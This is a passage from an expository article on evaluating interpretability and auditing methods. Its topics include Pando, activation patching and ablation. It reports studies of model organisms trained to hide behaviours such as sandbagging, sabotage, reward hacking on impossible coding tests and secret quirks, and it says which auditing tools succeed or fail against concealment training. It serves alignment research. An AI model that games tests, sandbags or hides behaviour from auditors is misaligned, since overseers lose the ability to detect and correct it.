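| Many varied openings that the target's answer must start with | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty, by adding a fixed vector to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the target model's inputs and outputs, with a second language model writing the prompts. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and had the milder concealment training. With the stronger concealment training, these tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

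A tool can also supply good evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found active features related to competitive programming, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Honesty steering misled the investigator, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued those instead. The success rate therefore measures the tool and the investigator together.

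The AuditBench hit rate also has no matching false alarm rate, because every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models, and reports that the investigators wrongly flagged all three in the first phase. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly and flagged neither of two harmless ones. But two harmless models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate, since a method that flags half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

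### When asking would have been enough

If a tool that reads activations raises an investigator's success rate, it may have provided information available only from the model's internals, or the investigator may have been able to get the same information by asking the model better questions. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder.

Asking a model questions can reveal a lot about its hidden behaviour. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, trained medical models to answer differently according to a patient's race, gender or age, and had an agent look for the bias. The agent did best on race and worst on age. When the models chose the biased answer, their written reasoning used the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in 9%. Across the 163 models, the agent's success without any access to internals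 correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's reasoning used the relevant attribute in these cases.

The Pando benchmark controls how much a model reveals about itself. Each model makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from ten fields such as brand, year and price. A hidden decision tree determines the answer. The simplest trees test one field ("yes if the year is 2010 or earlier") and the deepest test four. Zhong and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 100,000 examples each and kept those with more than 95% accuracy. They trained three groups:

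- **Faithful:** the model gives its answer and then the true reason.
- **No explanation:** the model learns only to answer.
- **False:** the model gives its answer and then a reason from another tree, which uses entirely different fields.

With 20 models for each combination of three groups, four depths and three kinds of decision, there are 720 in all.

The investigator sees ten inputs with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on the same ten inputs. GPT-5.1 writes down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applies it to 90 further inputs. The score is the percentage of the model's answers that the rule predicts correctly:

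| Information besides the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program searches for trees that fit | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

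The gradient and RelP, which uses a modified gradient calculation, score each field's contribution to the answer. The logit lens turns activations from the middle of the network into words by applying the network's final step early. The researchers get the stated reason by starting the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting the model continue.

Asking the model to explain itself works best when its explanation is faithful, and does worse than not asking when the explanation is false. When explanations are missing or false, the two gradient-based methods add about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing never add more than half a point.

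The last row makes even the gains harder to interpret. The program in that row has no access to the model's internals. It samples decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote. In the group with false explanations, it scores almost as high as RelP and higher than the plain gradient. It has an advantage because it is designed for rules that are trees, but its score shows that GPT-5.1 did not use all the information in the ten answers. A tool might therefore raise the score partly by helping the investigator use information it already had.

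RelP has stronger support from the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), which measures whether the investigator's rule names the right fields. Without explanations, the investigator scored 78.4% with RelP, 68.0% with the tree-searching program and 61.6% with the ten answers alone. Most of this advantage doesn't show up in accuracy because the investigator also has to find the right thresholds. RelP also helped more when there was less other evidence. With three answers instead of ten, it added about 10 points of accuracy when explanations were missing or false.

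### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on the benefit of any tool. Let D be the answers the investigator has seen, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. Let Acc* be the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the conditional mutual information, in nats. It measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the model's answer for someone who already knows D, V and X. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no carries ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

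The proof starts with the best predictor, which always picks the more probable answer. If it gives "yes" a probability of p, it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½|. The tool's output can improve this only by changing p, so the average gain in accuracy is at most the average change in p. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much a given amount of information can change a probability, which produces the square root.

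If a tool supplies 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √(0.02/2) = √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A tool can come very close to this limit. Suppose an investigator considers "yes" and "no" equally likely, and the tool's output moves the probability of "yes" to 0.6 half the time and to 0.4 the other half. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, and the tool supplies 0.0201 nats.

But the same kind of information can also be useless. If the probability of "yes" starts at 0.8 and the tool moves it to 0.7 or 0.9 equally often, the best prediction is still "yes" every time. The gain is therefore zero, although about 0.032 nats of information would allow a gain of up to 12.7 points.

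If the model's explanation already determines every answer, I is zero and no tool can improve on the best use of that explanation. So a test where the model's explanation is good can't establish the value of looking inside the model. But this limit applies to the best possible predictor, and the tree-searching program shows that a real investigator can do worse.

### Which field is read and which field decides

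To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores the tools gave to five fields in 80 of the car-buying models. Suppose one model decides by brand and another by colour. If a tool scores brand 9 and colour 3 in both, its scores depend only on the field being scored. If it gives the 9 to brand in the first model and to colour in the second, its scores depend on which field the model uses to decide.

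They measured how much of the variance in each tool's scores came from the identity of the field, and how much more came from whether the field was in the model's rule:

| Tool | Identity of the field | Whether the field is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, entries ranked by distinctiveness | 32.9% | 0.2% |
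| Sparse autoencoder, entries ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly showed that the model was processing a certain field, which it does whether or not the field affects the decision. Saliency maps that highlight every watermark, including those a classifier ignores, have a similar fault. The scores in the last row, by contrast, reflected neither the field's identity nor its role in the rule.

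The internals may still have contained the information. The sparse autoencoders came from a public collection made for the original Gemma models, so they may not have had entries for a rule added later. The scores also relied on automatic descriptions of the entries, because the researchers computed each field's score by adding up the entries whose descriptions mentioned it. However, an automated research agent tried 78 ways of improving the investigation over about 25 hours, including other uses of sparse autoencoders, and the best version beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points.

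### Traces left by narrow training

A planted behaviour can be easy to detect because of how the researchers planted it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms with a deliberately simple method. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of random web text and computed

δⱼ = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

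at each of the first five positions j. They then translated δⱼ into words, or added it to the model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary", although the passages had nothing to do with cakes.

An investigator with these results and five exchanges with the model identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the organisms. An investigator with 50 exchanges but without the results did so for 39%.

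Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by always favouring baking. To test this, they replaced the component of the activations along δⱼ with its value from the original model. Error on the training documents rose in all three models they tested, and error on ordinary text fell in two of them. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace, so a behaviour that emerged from such training might be much harder to detect with this method.

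They recommend mixing in as much unrelated text as possible when training model organisms. Even one unrelated document for every ten on the subject greatly weakened the traces. But mixing also made the models, particularly Llama 3.2 1B, learn the false facts less well, so the traces may have weakened partly because the behaviour did.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by matching the strength of the behaviour across models. They trained three harmless quirks into two small language models: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to produce 61 models, and adjusted the amount of training so that, with a few exceptions, versions of the same quirk appeared about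 equally often when the topic came up.

They also made 96 more by distillation, which trains a new model (the student) on another model's answers (the teacher's). The teacher was usually one of the 61 models and always had a different design from the student.

One of the four tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its success rate varied widely with the training method:

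| How the model acquired the quirk | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| All seven direct training methods | 41.1% |
| Preference training built into the model's original training | 10.8% |
| Distillation from any directly trained teacher | 16.3% |
| Distillation from teachers with added preference training | 6.0% |

Preference training uses pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. The method in the second row repeats a stage of the model's original training with the quirk worked into the data. Of the methods used, this is probably the closest to how a quirk would arise naturally. Distillation may hide a quirk because the student learns from its teacher's ordinary answers instead of from training texts written in an unusual style.

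Neither chance nor one bad training method explains the variation. Shuffling the training data made little difference, although the researchers tried this only on the baking quirk. The ranking of training methods often changed from one quirk, tool or base model to another. Changing the source of the training texts for the submarine quirk also changed how easily the tools detected it.

Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that Minder and colleagues recommend, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it substantially lowered the activation oracle's success rate twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times. Apart from steering, the two studies used different tools, and the later study had too few steering results to settle the matter. Sparse autoencoders helped the teams succeed in the game run by Marks and colleagues, but Szablewski and colleagues found little valid signal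 from the autoencoders they tested.

Planted behaviours can also be unrealistically hard to find. Wang and colleagues tested 80 of the Pando models that gave no explanation and found that training had damaged the models' general abilities, with chat-quality scores averaging 85.7% of the original model's. They then retrained the models on the same rules with preference training, which did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage from training may explain part of the logit lens's failure in Pando.

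The labels on planted behaviours can be misleading too. Wang and colleagues found that 12 of the 60 rules that were supposed to need two, three or four fields needed only one, because both branches of a test led to the same answer. They also ran the same investigator five times on one three-field model, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averaging over hundreds of models reduces this variation, but a result for a single model can depend heavily on chance.

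### Using a planted hit rate on a natural behaviour

Suppose an investigator uses an activation oracle to look for a natural quirk that 10% of similar models have. Suppose also that the false alarm rate is 5%. (Both figures are invented.) The calculation then depends on which of the measured success rates serves as the hit rate:

| Assumed hit rate | Chance of the quirk if the tool reports it | Chance if the tool doesn't |
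|---|---|---|
| 41.1%, from direct training | 48% | 6.4% |
| 16.3%, from distillation | 27% | 8.9% |

With the lower hit rate, finding nothing barely changes the investigator's opinion. Choosing between the rows requires knowing how the quirk arose, which may be unknown for a natural behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models made in many different ways. This would give a range of hit rates, but the range might not include the rate for natural behaviours. Traces of narrow training can make a planted behaviour easier to find than a natural one, and damage to the model can make it harder, so the hit rate for planted behaviours is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for natural ones.

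Success on planted behaviours shows that a method can work, and comparing methods on the same models shows which works better on those models. Some explanations of failure may also apply to behaviours that weren't planted. For example, if a tool's scores depend on which fields the model reads, and the model reads every field, the tool will be poor at identifying the field that decides the output, whether the rule was planted or learned in ordinary training.

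Many of the best results also depended on comparing the model with its version from before the quirk was trained in, and no such version may exist for a natural behaviour. There will also be no judge who knows the answer. An AuditBench run counts as a success if one of ten guesses is right, but someone investigating a natural behaviour would have to test all ten to find out which, if any, was right.

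## Testing an explanation by changing the network's internals

Even when nobody knows the right answer, researchers can test an explanation on the model it describes. If certain neurons in the pneumonia network carry the watermark's signal, changing their activations should change the diagnosis in a predictable way. Unlike tests with planted behaviours, which measure how a method performs on other models, this intervention gives evidence about the model in dispute. But the network may also react to the disturbance itself, so the result depends on what researchers replace the original activations with.

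### Three kinds of ablation

Suppose a neuron's activation adds directly to the pneumonia score. It is 10 on scans with the watermark and 8 on scans without it, and half of all scans have the watermark. On a watermarked scan, the three usual kinds of ablation give different results:

| Ablation | New activation | Drop in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 |
| Mean (the average over all scans) | 9 | 1 |
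| Resampled (the value from another scan) | 8 or 10 | 2 or 0 |

The watermark accounts for only 2 points. Zero ablation also removes the 8 points that the neuron adds on every scan, so it greatly overstates the watermark's effect. Mean ablation uses an average that no scan produces, and it understates the effect because that average includes watermarked scans. Resampling uses real values, but a single draw can be misleading. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took replacements from 15 other prompts and found that the effect varied substantially between draws. To isolate the watermark's effect, the engineer should take replacements only from scans without a watermark.

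The InterpBench results shifted depending on whether researchers zeroed or averaged the parts of the network outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 that circuit faithfulness scores also shift with this choice.

### Necessary parts and sufficient parts

Ablating a part tests whether the output needs it. To test whether the part is enough, researchers can ablate everything else, or insert the part's activation into a run that lacks the behaviour. These tests can disagree. Compare the earlier max(A, B) network, in which A and B both detect the watermark, with one that outputs min(A, B) instead:

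| Intervention | Output of max(A, B) | Output of min(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 0 on a scan with the watermark | 1 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 on a scan without it | 1 | 0 |

An engineer who only ablates parts will miss A in the first network, where it is sufficient but not necessary, and one who only inserts activations will miss it in the second, where it is necessary but not sufficient.

### Patching between two prompts

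Activation patching takes its replacement from a chosen input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris".
2. Store the activation of one part of the model.
3. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but give that part the stored activation.

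If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the part probably helps recall the location.

Researchers usually measure the change on a continuous scale. Let z be the model's logit (its raw score) for "Paris" minus its logit for "Rome". A normalised effect is then

(z after patching − z for the Colosseum) / (z for the Eiffel Tower − z for the Colosseum)

If z is −4 for the Colosseum, 4 for the Eiffel Tower and 2 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 75%. An effect of 0% means the patch didn't change z, and 100% means it changed z as much as changing the whole prompt would. The effects of different parts need not add up to 100%, because parts can be redundant or work only together.

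Counting how often the answer flips is simpler, but it can miss large effects. If patching raises z from −4 to −1, the normalised effect is 37.5%, but the model still answers "Rome".

### Testing a proposed algorithm

An interchange intervention tests a more specific claim than "this part matters". Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" by first finding the country and then looking up its capital. A researcher thinks activation P holds the country. To test this, they replace P with the value it takes when the model processes "What currency is used in the country where the Pyramids of Giza stand?"

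If P holds the country, the model should now answer "Cairo", which is not the right answer to either question. If P holds the final answer, the model should name the Egyptian pound. If P has no influence, the model should still answer "Paris". Repeating the test on many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, treat an accuracy of 100% as showing that the algorithm faithfully describes the network under the interventions performed. The restriction to those interventions matters because very flexible alignment maps can reach 100% even on random networks.

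Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests an explanation by replacing activations in ways that should make no difference according to that explanation. If P depends only on the country, the researcher can replace its value on one question about France with its value on any other, such as a question about the Louvre. The researcher also replaces every activation that is irrelevant under the explanation with its value from an arbitrary prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before. But a vague explanation can easily pass. If the explanation is only that P depends on the whole prompt, the researcher can't use a value from a different prompt, so the test changes nothing.

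### When other parts compensate

All these tests can mislead if the rest of the network responds to the change. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They compared a layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

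For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablating a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In the researchers' examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the drop in that logit. Ablation can therefore make an important layer look minor.

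*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten attention heads in GPT-2 XL were ablated, compensation came to 0.97 logits. It attributes 0.51 logits of this to parts other than the heads known for suppressing the answer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts of a network that compensate for an ablated part were already working against it, rather than being spares that switch on when it fails, as the name "self-repair" suggests. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict signal. They then varied the strength λ of this signal instead of only deleting it. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has its activation from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between.

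Within this range, the contribution of most later parts followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose a part has E(λ) = 1 − 3λ. Normally, at λ = 1, it lowers support for the verdict by 2. When the neuron is ablated, at λ = 0, it raises support by 1. The part follows the same linear rule at every λ, but a researcher who only ablated the neuron would see a gain of 3 and might call it repair. If a spare part switched on at some threshold, the plot of E against λ would bend there.

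Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three strengths and tested them at held-out strengths, where the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. This is good evidence that much of the compensation on this task existed before the ablation. But it covers only one task and one answer position, and they selected parts connected with words such as "true" and "false". Whichever account is right, an ablation still understates what the neuron contributes in the intact model.

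Their scale also shows how far an ablation can go beyond removing a signal. If m is the midpoint of the neuron's two natural values and Δ is the opposite statement's value minus the original one, then setting the neuron to v gives

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Zero ablation gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2, which puts the activation twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation. Mean ablation gives λ = 0 if the overall average is 4. But for another pair with activations of 5.5 and 4.5, mean ablation with the same average gives λ = −2. Standard ablations therefore apply a strength that varies between pairs and that the experimenter didn't choose.

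### A patch that activates a dormant pathway

Researchers often patch a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons, instead of a whole set of activations. Let b be the activations on the input being changed, a the activations on the other input, and v a direction of length 1. The patched activations are

b + ((a − b)·v)v

Makelov and colleagues used a tiny network to show that this can create an effect along a route the network doesn't normally use. The network turns an input x into three activations, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The signal passes through h₃. The first activation, h₁, varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second, h₂, is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0.

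Take b = (1, 0, 1) and a = (5, 0, 5), and patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂. The result is

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if the input had been 5. The difference in h₁ has leaked into h₂ and given it a value that no input produces. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries the signal, although h₃ still holds the old value. The parasite features described earlier exploit the same geometry.

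They then looked for the problem in GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification. To write "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", the model partly relies on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. Inserting the signal from a prompt with the names in the opposite order should push the model towards "John". They trained directions to have this effect and measured how much the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" shrank, with more than 100% meaning that the preference reversed on average:

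| What they patched | Reduction in the gap | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All activations in one MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| A learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

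In the MLP layer, most of the learned direction's effect depended on a disconnected part, which can't influence the output by itself, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. In the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, removing the disconnected part of the learned direction made little difference. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction was an illusion and the residual stream direction was faithful.

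### The reply and the answer to it

Wu and colleagues rejected the word "illusion". In their view, activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the output, and a learned direction that includes some of this variation reveals how the network represents information. They also showed that the check in the table can reject a good direction. In the tiny network, the right direction is that of h₃, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

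This calculation depends on leaving the shortened direction at its new length. Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a length of 1, and after rescaling, the patch gives 5. Removing the disconnected part of the illusory direction leaves a multiple of the same vector, (0, 2, 1), so that patch also gives 5. The check therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, which supports the objection in a different form. The check may work better in GPT-2, because the layer there has 768 outputs instead of one.

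Wu and colleagues also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, so they took a flip rate of 4.2% to mean that the method had failed to find any relevant structure. They had found accuracies of about 85% in earlier work on another model.

Makelov and colleagues defend the continuous measure because several parts often contribute to one answer. A part that removes nearly half of the gap is important, since three such parts would reliably flip the answer. They also found directions in GPT-2 XL that did change the model's answers to factual questions. Those effects disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of each direction, and patching the whole layer did almost nothing.

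Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the original paper's conference version. In it, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) keep the main claim but add that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. They also report a direction with an even stronger effect after randomizing the MLP layer's weights, so a strong effect doesn't require the layer to have learned anything. They recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream, through which all the information must pass, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

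The direction in the MLP layer allows some control over the answer, but the whole-layer result of −8% is strong evidence that GPT-2 doesn't normally use this layer to pass on the order of the names. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the layer could contain two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers would contain such pairs.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

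A newer study explains why learned directions so often look impressive. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. In the tiny network this is exact. Moving the input from 1 to 5 raises the output by 4, and the three directions contribute as follows:

| Direction | Change in the output |
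|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| All three | +4 |

Changing one direction can therefore affect the output more than changing the whole state, if the remaining directions push the output the other way. Distributed alignment search, the method used to learn the directions in GPT-2, usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such directions. In a small Qwen model judging film reviews, changing a learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

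Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of a real change of input. This removed most of the excess, which shows that the objective had caused it. Inside the networks, training with the usual objective also produced directions that had an effect at places where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

By this standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had an inflated effect, since its 140.7% exceeds the 123.6% from patching the whole residual stream. The direction may still point to the right signal, but the extra 17 points aren't evidence of a cleaner explanation. Patching the whole residual stream is a useful comparison because it involves no training and so can't overfit.

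However, it doesn't guarantee a natural state. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Grant and colleagues, who showed that interventions can push activations outside the network's normal distribution and activate hidden pathways. Suppose a researcher copies A's value from a scan with the watermark into a run on a scan without one, and leaves B unchanged. Each value is normal by itself, but if A and B always agree on real scans, the later layers have never received this combination.

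### Testing every subset of a group

A claim about a group of neurons leaves open how much of the group matters. In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, and the answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Yavuz studied similar effects in four smaller models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (November 2026), using groups of 12 neurons. Such a group has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

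The first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most and measured the margin, the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects of zeroing each neuron separately added up almost exactly to the effect of zeroing all 12 together. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 lowered the margin by 24%.

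But when Yavuz replaced the activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly constant. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed by only 0.12 from their average on other questions. The model needed this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons held information about any particular capital. They resemble the neuron in the first example that added 8 to every scan, and the random control couldn't reveal this.

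The second experiment used questions with two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to find Simba first and then Scar. Yavuz tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B on the 10 or 11 questions that each could answer with a sufficient margin. The patch took the activations of 12 selected neurons from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). A flip means that the model came to prefer the intermediate answer:

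| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Questions flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flipped a question | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The full group was therefore rarely necessary, and often two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. The groups were fairly specific to their questions. Patching them also changed the answers to rephrased versions, but had little effect when Yavuz applied the same kind of patch to other questions.

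Zero ablation and resampling also gave similar results here. For a separate group in Qwen3-1.7B, selected by zero ablation, zeroing the neurons lowered the margin by a median of 131% of its original size, and replacing their values with those from another question lowered it by 137%. These neurons responded to the content of the question. But patching the groups in the table with values from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the margin, by a median of 85% to 92%. Much of the shift towards "Simba" may therefore come from disrupting "Scar" rather than inserting "Simba".

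Redundancy was more common when the model was less confident. Across the three models, 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4 had two separate sufficient subsets, compared with 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by 1. If the margin is 2, any three neurons flip the answer, so the 12 neurons can be split into four separate sufficient groups. If the margin is 7, a flip takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. Finding no separate subsets for a confident answer therefore doesn't show that the answer has a unique mechanism.

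Yavuz calls the link with confidence exploratory, because the cut-off of 4 came from looking at the results for one of the models. The study is also small. Yavuz changed activations only at the last word of the prompt and used one random group per question. The models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the study didn't include a test of Goodfire's 18 neurons.

### What makes an intervention convincing

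An intervention is more persuasive if the researcher predicts a specific result beforehand. The prediction "the answer will change from Paris to Cairo" is much less likely to come true by accident than "the answer will change", since many kinds of damage can change an answer. Ahmad and colleagues made a specific numerical prediction when they fixed their lines before testing the remaining strengths.

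The result should also hold for more than one kind of ablation. When the methods give different results, as they did on the capital questions, the result from resampling is usually more relevant to a claim about what distinguishes one input from another.

Control interventions should match the real one in everything except the property being tested. Random neurons are a poor control if the intervention changes them much less than it changes the selected ones. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of vision models, uses controls that keep the size and position of the disturbance but remove its relation to what the block computed. It found that compensation depended on the block's content and not on the size of the disturbance.

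Finally, the activations should stay within the range that real inputs produce, both where the researcher intervenes and in later layers. The researcher can estimate this range by recording activations on a few thousand ordinary scans. The comparison should cover combinations of activations as well as single values, since the tiny network's patched state would look unusual mainly because h₂ is no longer 0.

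For the pneumonia network, the engineer could take the suspected neurons' activations from a scan without the watermark and insert them into a similar scan that has it. If the explanation is right, the score should fall about as much as it does when the engineer removes the watermark from the image. As a control, the engineer could insert activations from another watermarked scan, which should leave the score about the same. If the score falls just as far in the control, the swap itself is probably disrupting the network, and the fall isn't evidence that the neurons carry the watermark's signal.

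## Testing an explanation by the behaviour it predicts

If a pneumonia network relies on a watermark, changing the watermark on a scan should change the diagnosis. Anyone who can run the network can check this without seeing its weights or trusting the method that highlighted the watermark. The same approach works for any explanation that implies what a network will do on untested inputs.

### Pairs of inputs that differ in one feature

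The engineer first turns the explanation into a prediction that could fail. "The network uses the watermark" becomes "erasing the watermark will turn many positive diagnoses negative, and erasing something else of the same size won't". The engineer then makes an edited copy of each scan that differs only in the watermark, makes control copies with other edits, and counts the changes. Suppose 200 scans have both the watermark and a positive diagnosis (the counts are invented):

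| Edit to the same 200 scans | Diagnoses that became negative |
|---|---|
| Erase the watermark | 124 (62%) |
| Erase an equally large patch in another corner | 9 (4.5%) |
| Replace the watermark with equally bright lettering | 118 (59%) |

The difference of 57.5 percentage points between the first two rows is the part of the effect due to what the engineer erased rather than to the erasing itself. The last row narrows the explanation further, because swapping one piece of bright lettering for another would have changed few diagnoses if the model responded to all bright lettering alike. The engineer can paste the watermark into negative scans to test whether it is also enough to produce a positive diagnosis.

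Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, used such pairs to test a classifier that detects objects in photographs. When they hid the people in photographs that contained a tennis racket, the classifier's prediction about the racket changed 63% of the time. A saliency map for one of these photographs had suggested that the person didn't matter to the prediction.

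Hiding a person behind a grey box might confuse a classifier for other reasons, but unedited photographs showed the same pattern. The classifier found 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without. Rackets may look different when nobody is holding them, but the two results support each other because they have different weaknesses.

### Failed predictions and poor edits

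Suppose erasing the watermark had changed only 11 of the 200 diagnoses. The explanation might be false, but the edit might also have left a faint outline that the network still recognises. To check the edit, the engineer can try it on a network known to rely on the watermark, such as one trained on scans with random labels and a watermark that matches each label. If that network's answers don't change either, the edit is faulty.

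Even a perfect edit to the watermark may not change the diagnosis if the network can also identify the hospital from the rest of the scan. The failed prediction then shows that the network doesn't need the watermark, but the network may still use it.

Editing text raises similar problems. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing a function `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. In 26 of 30 responses, the model said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns 2 to 11. When the investigators renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, which suggests that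 the original names caused it.

Renaming the parameters is a clean edit because it leaves the calculation unchanged. Other edits change several things at once, or affect behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason. For example, the name of a story's heroine may change from Sarah to Anna after any small change in wording. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases before using the results to score explanations.

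### Retraining without the feature

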